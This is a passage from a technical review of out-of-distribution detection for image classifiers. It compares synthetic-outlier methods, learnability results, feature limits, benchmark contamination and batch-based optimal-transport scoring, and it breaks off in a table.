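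Sun and Liu give two theoretical reasons to prefer the energy. The first is a link to distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst distribution within a given transport cost of the data. The energy appears in that problem, but only as a normalising term at the training points. This does not show that high-energy points make the best outliers, and Sun and Liu do not claim that SBOG solves the robust problem. The second reason is a proof that, with enough training data, the energy computed from a sample puts each of a fixed set of candidates on the same side of the threshold as the energy of the full distribution would. They also prove that nearest-neighbour distance needs very large samples to resolve small distances in many dimensions. This favours smooth scores in general, including kernel density estimates, which are just as smooth as the energy.

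### From energy to images

SBOG follows the same route as Dream-OOD. As Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, explain, Dream-OOD picks its outlier vectors by nearest-neighbour distance, in the same way as NPOS. SBOG puts the energy in place of nearest-neighbour distance and adds a semantic filter:

1. Train an encoder to match the embeddings of the class names, as in Dream-OOD, and store 1,000 feature vectors per class.
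2. Compute the energy of every stored vector, and use those with the highest energies as anchors.
3. Around an anchor, create 256 proposals by adding Gaussian noise, and rescale each to length one.
4. Reject proposals whose energy is below a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the energies of the class's own training vectors.
5. Apply the semantic filter, which rejects proposals whose cosine similarity to the embedding of the class name is too low.
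6. Of the remaining proposals, keep the one with the highest energy and decode it into an image with the diffusion model.

SBOG repeats this until it has 10,000 outliers per class, then trains the detector on the images. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.012 in each of 768 dimensions, so a typical proposal is about 18° from its anchor.

The semantic filter helps keep outliers from drifting into another class. It raised from 38% to 82% the share of candidates whose nearest training vector came from the intended class. This is good evidence for the filter, but the filter compares each proposal with a class name and does not use transport.

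### Results on ImageNet-100

The table compares the methods on ImageNet-100, averaged over four test sets: plants from iNaturalist, two sets of scene photographs, and Textures. All values are percentages. The first two rows show detectors that don't use synthetic outliers, for comparison.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.08 | 90.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 41.38 | 91.20 |
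| VOS | 49.02 | 90.03 |
| NPOS | 44.00 | 89.04 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 |
| BOOD | 35.37 | 92.44 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 93.32 |
| GOOD | 17.68 | 96.30 |
| SBOG | 15.33 | 96.90 |

VOS and NPOS place synthetic outliers in feature space, and both did worse here than plain nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no extra training. The methods that generate images did better, and two of them, GOOD and SBOG, did far better than the rest.

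GOOD (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates outliers with a diffusion model instead of transport. During generation, it repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the energy of the classifier's logits or the nearest-neighbour distance of its features. GOOD's low FPR95 comes mainly from its detection score, which combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance, rather than from these outliers. When Gao and colleagues trained with the same outliers but used the ordinary energy score, FPR95 was 30.8%, only 3 points better than NCIS. GOOD sets the balance between energy and distance in its combined score by comparing the whole test set with held-out ID images.

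If SBOG scores each test image alone, as Dream-OOD and BOOD do, the fairer comparison is between its 15.3% and GOOD's 30.8%, and its lead is very large. The number of images could explain part of this lead. SBOG generates 10,000 outliers per class, or a million images in total, ten times as many as Dream-OOD. At the speed Liao and colleagues measured for BOOD, this would take about 75 hours. But GOOD used only 23,000 images and still beat Dream-OOD with the ordinary energy score, so the number of images isn't the only factor.

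SBOG's lead also depends on the dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its average FPR95 was 12.4%, worse than BOOD's 10.7%. Sun and Liu copied the figures for BOOD and GOOD from other papers and left both methods out of their formal ranking because neither had official code available. They do not report how SBOG affects ID accuracy. With GOOD, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 87.6% to 87.2%. SBOG's tests on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 include no near-OOD images.

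### Energy against ordinary density scores

Sun and Liu ran several experiments in which they replaced the energy with nearest-neighbour distance or a kernel density estimate. One concerned the choice of anchors for images. Another used time series, such as readings from servers, spacecraft and water plants, and a detector called CARLA that learns from artificial anomalies. They measured CARLA's success by the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In a third, they simulated time series from known distributions so that they could calculate the true border of the normal data.

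| Rule | Images: similarity to class name | Images: diversity | Time series: average F1 | Simulation: outliers in the true border region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.490 | 0.635 | 0.390 | 30% |
| Kernel density | 0.464 | 0.626 | 0.393 | 31% |
| SBOG | 0.691 | 0.835 | 0.432 | 63% |

SBOG clearly did best in every column. In the simulation, it put twice as many outliers in the right place as the other rules did, but it covered the border unevenly and reached only about 1% of the worst-covered region. Its advantage was smaller when a detector was trained on the outliers. The area under the detector's precision–recall curve was 0.90 with outliers from SBOG and 0.83 with outliers from kernel density.

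The image comparison is less informative than it looks because it does not include FPR95. Sun and Liu also report a "yield" of 0.49 for SBOG and about 0.27 for the alternatives. Yield is the share of proposals that pass the semantic filter multiplied by their average Sinkhorn energy, so it favors SBOG, which selects for high energy.

These differences are also hard to attribute to transport. With cosine distance, the energy and a Gaussian density estimate of matching width rank all points identically, so they would choose the same anchors. If they chose different ones, the cause must be the width of the Gaussian bumps, the set of training vectors used or some other detail. SBOG makes several such choices. For images, it computes the energy from only the 128 training vectors nearest to the anchor. For time series, it first drops the 8% of training vectors with the highest energies. These may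 well be good choices, but any density score could use them too.

A better test would give Dream-OOD the same semantic filter and the same number of images, and compare FPR95. Sun and Liu do measure how one transport component affects detection. In a "robust" version of SBOG, the encoder learns to keep each image close to its class name under the worst small changes, with size measured by transport cost. FPR95 fell from 15.3% to 14.8% on ImageNet-100 but rose from 12.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-100, and both changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

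## The view that features and test sets matter more

The methods described so far differ in how they score a feature vector or where they place artificial outliers. Critics doubt that either choice matters much for near-OOD inputs. If an encoder gives wolves and dogs the same feature vectors, no score based on those vectors can separate them. And if a test set of supposedly unfamiliar images contains familiar objects, a good detector will look worse than it is.

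Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take this view furthest in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that training a classifier only to tell known classes apart does nothing to make it learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else, and that changing the score cannot make up for this.

### The best score that the features allow

Paplhám and colleagues derive the result that no score can beat the density ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x). The same result applies to feature vectors, so a detector that receives only z = g(x) can do no better than the ratio of the two densities at z. An encoder can lose information about x but cannot add any, so the best possible detection from z is never better than the best possible from x, and may be much worse.

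Li and colleagues' simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of images from these classes correctly. Its feature vectors for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

The limit is easy to work out if dogs have exactly the same distribution of feature vectors as cats, and the test set has equal numbers of airplanes, cats and trucks. The density ratio is then zero for airplanes and trucks, and the same positive number for all cats and dogs. A random dog outscores any airplane or truck and ties with any cat, so

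AUROC = 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 83%.

The detector achieves this respectable-looking result by treating every cat as a possible outlier. To accept 95% of the ID images, it has to accept 85% of the cats, and therefore 85% of the dogs.

The overlap doesn't fully explain the Mahalanobis result, which is 29 points below this limit. The score treats all three classes alike, because nothing in the training data indicates that the unfamiliar inputs will resemble cats rather than trucks. The detector therefore has two separate problems, the information lost in the features and the lack of information about where OOD inputs will fall.

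Li and colleagues measured both problems on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on examples of both ID and OOD feature vectors. No real detector has such examples. On the harder datasets even the Oracle made many errors, which they call irreducible. (Strictly, the limit belongs to the density ratio, which need not be linear, so a more flexible classifier might make fewer.)

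They then used some of the Oracle's information in the Mahalanobis score by keeping only the principal components that worked best for a particular OOD dataset. AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the Oracle. But the selected components did not carry over to other datasets. With one of the transformers, the components that helped most on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other ImageNet categories, made it harder to detect textures and plants.

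Even a perfect model of the ID data would not solve the second problem. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions like those in the earlier toy case, with a gap of 2. A detector that flags whatever is improbable under the true ID distribution has an AUROC of 86%, because it also flags ID inputs in the left tail, where OOD inputs hardly ever fall. Ranking inputs by their value gives 92%, the highest possible. Similarly, when Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix for ImageNet features with the identity matrix, detection steadily improved even though the model fit the ID data less and less well.

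Logit-based scores do not separate uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity with the input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%.

### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when a detector can succeed in principle. They call OOD detection learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm, trained only on ID data, works for all of them. Its error must approach the lowest error that its family of classifiers allows as the training set grows. They prove that this is impossible under three assumptions:

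1. The share α of OOD inputs at test time is unknown and can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
2. For at least one pair of distributions in the collection, ID and OOD inputs overlap, meaning that both have positive density throughout some region of non-zero size.
3. For that pair, some classifiers in the family come arbitrarily close to zero error on ID inputs, and some (possibly different ones) come arbitrarily close to zero error on OOD inputs.

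The second half of the third assumption is easy to meet, since a classifier that flags everything makes no errors on OOD inputs.

A small example shows why the result holds. Suppose a fifth of the ID inputs and a fifth of the OOD inputs fall in the same region and look exactly alike there. A detector that accepts the whole region has an error of 0.2α, and one that flags it has an error of 0.2(1 − α), so accepting is better only when α is below one half. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so α cannot be estimated from them, and no algorithm can make the right choice in every case.

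The theorem does not rule out a useful detector for an "unlearnable" problem. In this example, either choice is wrong on at most a fifth of the inputs. AUROC also avoids the difficulty with α, because it does not depend on a threshold. However, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) adapt the theory to the usual evaluation metrics in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and again find impossibility results for some scenarios.

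In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can be unlearnable even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, because a finite sample is consistent with too many different ID distributions. Detection becomes learnable if the two regions are separated by at least a fixed distance, although the number of training examples needed may depend on the distribution. If the ID region also has a bounded diameter, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution.

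Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for far-OOD inputs, and show that nearest-neighbour distance works for them under suitable conditions. They suggest that some near-OOD tasks involve overlap and may be unlearnable, but leave the question open. A photograph of a wolf is not also a photograph of a dog, so the images need not overlap, but the encoder determines whether a gap remains between their feature vectors.

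### Larger encoders

The classic evidence for better features is *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it raised the best AUROC from 85% to 96% by using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The AUROC rose to 98.7% with one example image from each OOD class and to 99.46% with ten. The scores computed on small networks in the earlier sections are all much lower, and POT averaged 86.5% on the near sets for CIFAR-100.

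But the pretrained encoder had already learned to recognise the "unfamiliar" classes, because its training data, ImageNet-21K, includes dogs, ships, trucks and the other things shown in CIFAR-10. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, warn that this kind of overlap can inflate detection results. Pretraining would also help a deployed system if the unfamiliar inputs were everyday objects, but the results are less informative about inputs that are rare in the pretraining data, such as a new kind of manufacturing defect.

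Larger models don't remove the limit either. Li and colleagues tested models up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. Even this model had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD by their measure. The best of six ordinary scores was always worse than the Oracle, and the gap remained large as the models grew. This gap counts partly against the view that features are the main obstacle, because the largest model's features would support an AUROC of up to about 95% and the scores don't reach it.

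More recent work uses vision-language models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar vectors, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the known classes and needs no training images. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that also compare the image with phrases such as "an unrelated object". An image counts as ID if it matches a known class much better than it matches these phrases. The method outperformed detectors that use images alone, which the researchers attribute to how CLIP represents the meaning of images. It also worked well on noisy images, but rewording the phrases could badly hurt its performance.

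### Transport on vision-language features

*OT-DETECTOR* combines CLIP with optimal transport, and its ablations let readers compare a better score with better features. It changes the features by taking 256 random crops of each image and discarding those that CLIP labels differently from the whole image. It then averages the 20 crops with the clearest labels, giving clearer ones more weight.

To score the test images, the method computes a regularized transport plan between the whole test set and the names of the known classes. Each test image has the same mass, and so does each class name. An image's score combines its share of the transport cost with the largest amount of mass it exchanges with any one class name.

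The table shows the average results, in per cent, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data and photographs of plants, scenes and textures as the OOD data. The baseline is softmax confidence, computed from the similarities between an image and the class names.

| Features | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Softmax confidence | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| Whole image | Transport cost | 43.8 | 90.9 |
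| Whole image | Largest mass | 31.3 | 92.1 |
| Whole image | Cost and mass | 29.5 | 92.9 |
| Selected crops | Softmax confidence | 38.7 | 91.3 |
| Selected crops | Transport cost | 29.3 | 93.7 |
| Selected crops | Largest mass | 27.9 | 93.3 |
| Selected crops | Cost and mass | 23.7 | 94.5 |

Changing only the score lowered FPR95 by 13 points, while changing only the features lowered it by 4. The score therefore mattered more here, although the best result required changing both. Transport cost, the quantity closest to the one POT uses, helped with the selected crops but not with whole images.

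The largest mass is closely related to the baseline. Dividing an image's masses by their total gives the same expression as in the column-entropy score, with class names in place of training images. Without the factors a_i, which depend on the other test images, the largest of these values is softmax confidence with temperature λ. The factors give every class name an equal share of the test set. The 11-point gain from largest mass must therefore come from this balancing, a different temperature, or both.

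The weight given to each quantity also affects the comparison with other methods. *OT-DETECTOR* uses a different weight for each OOD dataset, which requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. With the best single weight, the average FPR95 is 24.8%, still slightly better than the 25.4% of NegLabel, which compares each image with a large collection of words unrelated to the known classes.

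The method's lead is larger on harder tests, in which the ID and OOD classes are similar subsets of ImageNet. Its average FPR95 is 8.0%, compared with 12.9% for NegLabel and 22.7% for softmax confidence. The ablation does not cover these tests, so the relative importance of crops and transport for near-OOD images is unknown.

### Which score suits which features

Better features help some scores more than others. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, and scores that use the geometry of the feature space became more competitive on images further from the training data. On the transformers, the best scores mostly measured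 how well a few principal directions could reconstruct a feature vector.

They link these differences to neural collapse. As a classifier trains, the feature vectors of each class tend to move closer to their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with them. Scores that rely on prototypes or class boundaries worked better on networks where this collapse had gone further. This is relevant to POT because distance to a prototype is most informative when the class is a tight cluster around it.

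Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a model that uses eight measurements of collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network, without any OOD data for that network. They developed it on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%. This comparison favours the shortlist because they judged it by its best member, while a user would still have to pick one.

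They also found that removing the lowest-variance directions of the ID features broadly improves detection on convolutional networks. This qualifies Li and colleagues' claim that detectors cannot find the relevant directions without OOD data, since ID data alone at least helped to remove some unhelpful ones. It is also in some tension with GCOS, which places its outliers in the low-variance directions that such a filter removes.

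Industrial sorting tests fine distinctions more strictly. Krumpl and colleagues photographed more than three million small objects as they fell through a sorting machine. In one of their four tasks, a classifier learns 12 varieties of wheat that look much the same to a non-expert, and a ResNet-18 classifies 95% of the test images correctly. The near-OOD images show other foods. The table gives near-OOD results for seven of the 22 post-hoc methods, averaged over all four tasks and two network architectures. FPR99 is like FPR95, but its threshold accepts 99% of ID inputs, because a food producer cannot afford to throw away 5% of good grain.

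| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 45.4 | 66.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 84.3 | 43.8 | 65.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.3 | 48.2 | 68.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 79.9 | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 59.8 | 78.7 |
| RankFeat | 50.5 | 92.4 | 97.7 |

All these scores use the same trained networks, but their AUROC ranges from chance level to 88%. Their ranking also differs from the one on ImageNet's near sets, where Mahalanobis distance did much worse than softmax confidence. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to their dataset, whose uniform images of single objects produce more orderly feature clusters than ImageNet's varied scenes.

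GRAM's success shows a gap in the argument that features limit detection. It uses correlations between activations in the network's intermediate layers, which may preserve details that the last layer has discarded. A limit computed from the last layer's features therefore need not apply to detectors that use earlier layers.

Larger models such as vision transformers and CLIP had no clear advantage on these images. Falling grains of wheat are presumably rare in their pretraining data, so this result fits the suspicion that pretraining helps most when that data already includes the unfamiliar classes.

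Training can also improve the features directly. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) work on fine-grained open-set recognition, where a classifier must recognise known classes and reject similar new ones. During training, their method pulls an image towards its class more strongly if it is close to a competing class, and less strongly if it already stands out clearly from other classes. They report gains of up to 4.7% in AUROC and in accuracy on the known classes. They also cite a 2022 finding that ordinary classifiers, if trained well enough, can match or beat methods designed for open-set recognition.

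### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

Older OOD test sets for ImageNet contained many images that were not OOD. Krumpl and colleagues describe two causes. Sometimes an OOD category overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". Other times the category is new but a known object happens to be in the image, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Correctly accepting such an image counts as a mistake on these benchmarks.

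The effect on the measured results is easy to calculate. Suppose a share c of the OOD images really show known classes and get the same scores as ID images. If a detector's true AUROC is A, the measured value is

(1 − c)A + c/2.

With contamination c at 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 95% appears to reach 90.5%, and one at 75% appears to reach 72.5%. The better detector's AUROC drops more, so contamination makes good and bad detectors look more alike. A true FPR95 of 20% would appear as 27.5%.

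Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built NINCO, a test set of hand-checked images from 64 classes, to avoid this problem. Many detectors worked better than earlier tests had suggested. But most did not work reliably across classifiers, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even simple tests on artificial images.

NINCO is small, so a few unusual classes can affect the average. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, but they come from ImageNet-21K, so a network may have been pretrained on them. SSB-hard, the near-OOD set on which POT had its clear lead over other methods, also comes from ImageNet-21K.

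Near-OOD detection is hard even with clean data. Krumpl and colleagues ran one class at a time through their machine, cleaned the machine between runs and photographed each object only once. Contamination should therefore be very low, but the best detector they tested still accepts more than a third of near-OOD images as in-distribution.

### Near and far depend on the classifier

A "near" or "far" label describes a pair of datasets, but difficulty also depends on which one the classifier has to recognise. In the hard tests in *OT-DETECTOR*, softmax confidence on CLIP features accepts 2.3% of the OOD images when ten ImageNet classes are ID and a hundred are OOD, but 66.4% when the two sets are swapped. The swap doesn't change the images, the encoder or any ordinary distance between the two datasets. The rate probably rises because an unfamiliar image is more likely to resemble one of a hundred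 known classes than one of ten.

Detection can also vary greatly among inputs in a test set that share a label. In an experiment with almonds as the ID data, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, a near-OOD food, but also 90.6% of wood pellets, which Krumpl and colleagues classify as far-OOD. Pellets are an exception, since the average for far-OOD objects was much lower, but a food producer would want to catch them. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than chance on striped textures, although textures are also supposed to be far from ImageNet's objects.

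Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier replace the fixed labels with measured distances. They compute four distances between CLIP's vectors for the ID data and for each OOD dataset, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. House numbers are in the mid group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. The method is more consistent than sorting by hand, but its distances are specific to CLIP, and the classifier under test may lack the features that CLIP uses to separate the datasets.

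### What a better score can still achieve

Research on scores is still useful, because companies often cannot replace a network that they have deployed. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) show how much a simple change of formula can matter. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others. If two images both have a largest logit of 25, but the other logits average 15 for one and 20 for the other, the largest logit alone cannot separate them. LogitGap can, because it is 10 for the first image and 5 for the second.

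Liang and colleagues report that LogitGap consistently beats both the largest logit and softmax confidence in experiments on CLIP features. Their proof that it outperforms softmax confidence requires a temperature above 2(C − 1) for C classes, which is 1,998 for ImageNet-1k and far higher than detectors normally use.

Training with outliers, by contrast, can change the features and so raise the limit. But Li and colleagues found that the benefit depends heavily on the choice of outliers. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". It then detected bottles and cans well, since these resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Hamsters and mice are the near-OOD inputs that matter most here, and the training outliers did not teach the network to separate them from porcupines.

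In their experiments, outlier exposure also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on CIFAR-10 images with altered style or quality but familiar classes. A network trained to produce uncertain predictions for all unusual inputs will also produce them for unusual images of familiar classes.

The evidence therefore supports a moderate version of the critics' view. When known and unknown classes have the same features, as cats and dogs do in the three-class network, no score based on those features can tell them apart. But many detectors perform well below the limit set by the features, since ordinary scores fall far short of the Oracle and differ widely from one another on the same network.

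Comparing test inputs with one another does not remove the limit. If the inputs arrive independently and both densities are known, the other inputs in a batch provide no further information about whether a particular one is OOD. In practice the OOD density is unknown, and any OOD inputs in a batch are samples from it. Using the whole batch can therefore bring a score closer to the limit, because it provides some of the information about the OOD density that was available to the Oracle but is not available to ordinary detectors.

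## Whether the gain comes from transport or from seeing other test inputs

POT scores inputs in mixed batches of 512, while nearly all of the 21 methods it outperformed score each input alone. Its lead could come from transport, from access to the other inputs, or from both. The published comparisons can't separate these explanations, because Ke and colleagues didn't test the single-input methods with access to the batch or POT without it. But the formulas show what the batch contributes, and several experiments offer indirect evidence.

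### Where the batch enters the score

The other test inputs affect POT in two ways. The marginal constraint on the prototypes fixes the total mass each prototype sends to the batch, and the batch mean M determines where the virtual outliers lie.

Suppose each input must still receive its mass of 1/m, but the prototypes may send any amount. Without regularization, the cheapest plan supplies every input from its nearest prototype, so

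T_j = (1/m) · min over i of E_ij.

Without the constraint on the prototype masses, an input's transport cost is its distance to the nearest prototype, which doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. With regularization, the cost becomes an average of the distances to all prototypes, weighted toward the nearer ones, and still doesn't depend on the other inputs. So the transport cost T differs from an ordinary distance score because of the constraint on the prototype masses. SBOG's energy also lacks this constraint.

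A batch of one shows what remains of the full score when there are no other inputs. The batch mean is then the input itself, and each virtual outlier lies ω − 1 times as far from the input as its prototype does. Hence T* = (ω − 1)T, and

T − T* = (2 − ω)T,

where T is now the average distance to all the prototypes, weighted by their masses. This is a poor score. With prototypes at 0 and 4, an input at 2, in the middle of the gap, has the same average distance as an input exactly on a prototype. If ω is above 2, the ranking even reverses. POT therefore needs a batch to work at all, whereas nearest-prototype distance does not.

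### A limiting case: a linear classifier learned from the batch

The role of the batch is easiest to see when λ is very large and the cost is the squared distance. The following derivation is not in Ke and colleagues' paper, and POT uses unsquared distances and a tuned λ.

As λ grows, the transport plan tends to γ_ij = p_i/m, where p_i is the mass of prototype i. Let η̄ = Σ p_i η_i be the weighted mean of the prototypes. The cost of an input z is then

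T = (1/m) Σ p_i ‖z − η_i‖² = (1/m) (‖z‖² − 2 z·η̄ + Σ p_i ‖η_i‖²).

If each virtual outlier has the mass of its prototype, T* has the same form, with η̄ replaced by the mean of the virtual outliers, η̄ + ω(M − η̄). The term ‖z‖² cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

T − T* = constant + (2ω/m) z·(M − η̄).

Because the constant is the same for every input in the batch, the score ranks inputs by how far they lie along the direction from the average prototype to the batch mean.

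Now suppose that a share α of the batch is OOD and that the ID inputs in the batch average η̄, as they should if their class proportions match the training data. Then

M − η̄ = α(M_out − η̄),

where M_out is the mean of the OOD inputs. The direction runs from the ID mean to the OOD mean, so the score is a linear classifier that has learned from the unlabelled batch which way the OOD inputs lie. If the ID and OOD feature vectors each followed a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, this would be the same ranking as the ideal ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x).

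The earlier example with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) illustrates this. The batch has one ID input at each prototype and two outsiders at (2, 1). In the limiting case, T is 2 for the ID inputs and 1.25 for the outsiders, so T alone ranks them wrongly because the outsiders lie between the prototypes. Subtracting T* with ω = 2 changes the scores to −0.25 for the ID inputs and 0.25 for the outsiders. All of the correct information here comes from the batch mean.

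The real method approaches this limit when λ is large. Ke and colleagues found that AUROC then levels off, which they attribute to the plan becoming uniform. A uniform plan requires no optimisation, so any remaining detection performance comes from average distances and the batch mean, not from matching inputs to prototypes.

### Batches with few, no or mixed outsiders

How useful the direction M − η̄ is depends on how many OOD inputs the batch contains. If there are none, the difference consists of sampling error and any class imbalance, so the score ranks in-distribution inputs along an arbitrary direction. If there are only a few, the sampling error can outweigh the useful part of the difference.

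A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the 512 features vary independently with standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by a shift of 2 in some direction. A detector that knew the direction would have an AUROC of 92%. If it must estimate the direction from the batch mean, the effective gap between the scores is about

4α / √(4α² + 512/m),

which gives the following AUROC values.

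| Share of OOD inputs | Batch of 32 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% | 61% | 87% |
| 1% | 50% | 51% | 57% |

These numbers exaggerate the problem for POT, which also uses the distances to individual prototypes when λ is moderate. Real feature vectors also tend to vary mostly in far fewer than 512 directions. But the pattern should still hold, and it is unfavourable for a system that receives one unfamiliar input in a thousand.

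Mixed kinds of OOD input cause another problem, because the batch mean only reflects their average. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 4, with one ID input on each, and there are OOD inputs at −3 and 7. The batch mean is 2, the same as the average prototype, so M − η̄ is zero and all four inputs get the same score. Nearest-prototype distance separates the ID inputs from the OOD inputs perfectly. In less symmetrical cases, the direction of M − η̄ is set by the most common kind of OOD input, and a rare kind on the opposite side is scored as more in-distribution than the ID inputs.

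Scores from different batches are also hard to compare. The following example uses the limiting case with ω = 1.2. Zero is the average ID score in a batch with no OOD inputs, and the unit is the squared distance between the ID and OOD means, divided by m. In a batch that is half OOD, the ID inputs average −0.36 and the OOD inputs 0.84, so a threshold midway between them is 0.24. In a batch that is one-tenth OOD, the averages are −0.01 and 0.23, so the same threshold would accept an OOD input with the average score.

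Ke and colleagues pool the scores from all batches before they compute AUROC and FPR95. This is harmless in their experiments because they divide the test set at random, so every batch has about the same mix of inputs. In deployment the mix can change from hour to hour, and a threshold chosen on one mix may not work well on another.

### Unequal class shares

The constraint on the prototype masses can also penalise familiar inputs, as an earlier example showed. A similar example shows how much regularization helps. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 4, each with mass 1/2, and the inputs are at 0.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 7, each with mass 1/4. Only the input at 7 is out-of-distribution, but without regularization the transport plan moves the surplus 1/4 of mass from the prototype at 0 to the input at 3.8.

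| Input | Nearest prototype | Transport, no regularization | Transport, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

Without regularization, the familiar input at 3.8 has a transport cost of 0.95, higher than the outsider's 0.75. Regularization restores the right order by spreading the surplus over all three inputs, though the two familiar inputs still have far higher costs than the input at 0.2. The harm therefore depends on λ, which Ke and colleagues tune on data with an ordinary mix of classes.

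Virtual outliers don't correct the imbalance. If a batch contains many dogs, its mean moves towards dogs. In the limiting case, the score then rises in that direction, so dogs look less familiar.

A natural remedy is unbalanced transport, which lets the prototypes deviate from their assigned masses for a penalty. In the example, supplying the input at 3.8 from the prototype at 4 instead of the one at 0 reduces the transport distance by 3.6 per unit of mass. If the penalty is below 3.6 per unit, the plan switches to the nearest prototype and the false alarm disappears. A penalty of zero gives the nearest-prototype distance for every input, and an infinite penalty enforces the assigned masses exactly.

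Partial transport goes further and moves only a fixed share of the total mass. If it moves three-quarters of the mass in the example, the optimal plan sends mass to the inputs at 0.2, 3.8 and 4.1 from their own prototypes and none to the OOD input. This is the desired result, but choosing three-quarters required knowing that a quarter of the batch was OOD. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances for bridging the gap between outlier detection and drift detection* (2021) applies the idea to outliers and to drift, which is a gradual change in the data as a whole. Ke and colleagues do not report a version of POT with either relaxed constraint.

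### Batch size, tuning and the size of the test sets

The most direct published evidence comes from Ke and colleagues, who varied the batch size with ImageNet-1k as the ID data and the vision transformer as the network. Larger batches improved detection, which they attribute to a better approximation of the true test distribution. With batches of 32, POT had an average AUROC of 93.18%. This must be the far-OOD average, because POT reaches only 83.95% on the near-OOD sets even with batches of 512.

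Ke and colleagues present this figure as evidence that POT beats its competitors, including NAC-UE, even with small batches, but they refer to NAC-UE's results on CIFAR-100. On the network and data used for this figure, NAC-UE has an AUROC of 93.13% without using other test inputs. POT's lead is therefore 3.65 points with batches of 512 and 0.05 points with batches of 32, so nearly all of its advantage over the best single-input method on these data depends on a large batch. The distances to the prototypes must help as well, because a score that relied on the batch mean alone would probably have suffered more from small batches. There is no such comparison for near-OOD images.

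The gain could also come from tuning. Ke and colleagues tune λ and ω on the images that OpenOOD reserves from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test sets. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the near-OOD results, because the other methods could tune on the same images and POT gained most on CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard, which come from other collections.

The share of OOD images in the tuning data may matter more than where the data comes from. The tuning data for CIFAR-100 has 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,000 ID images, and the tuning data for ImageNet-1k has 1,763 OpenImage-O images and 5,000 ID images. If the tuning batches mix them in these proportions, they are 50% and 26% OOD. A value of ω that works well for such batches may work poorly when OOD inputs are rare.

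The two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k offer a natural test because one is eight times as large as the other. From their wording, Ke and colleagues seem to mix the ID images with one OOD dataset at a time. They have 45,000 ID images left after setting aside the tuning images, which gives the shares below. Each lead is POT's AUROC minus that of the best baseline.

| | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
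| OOD images | 49,000 | 5,879 |
| Share of the test inputs | 52% | 12% |
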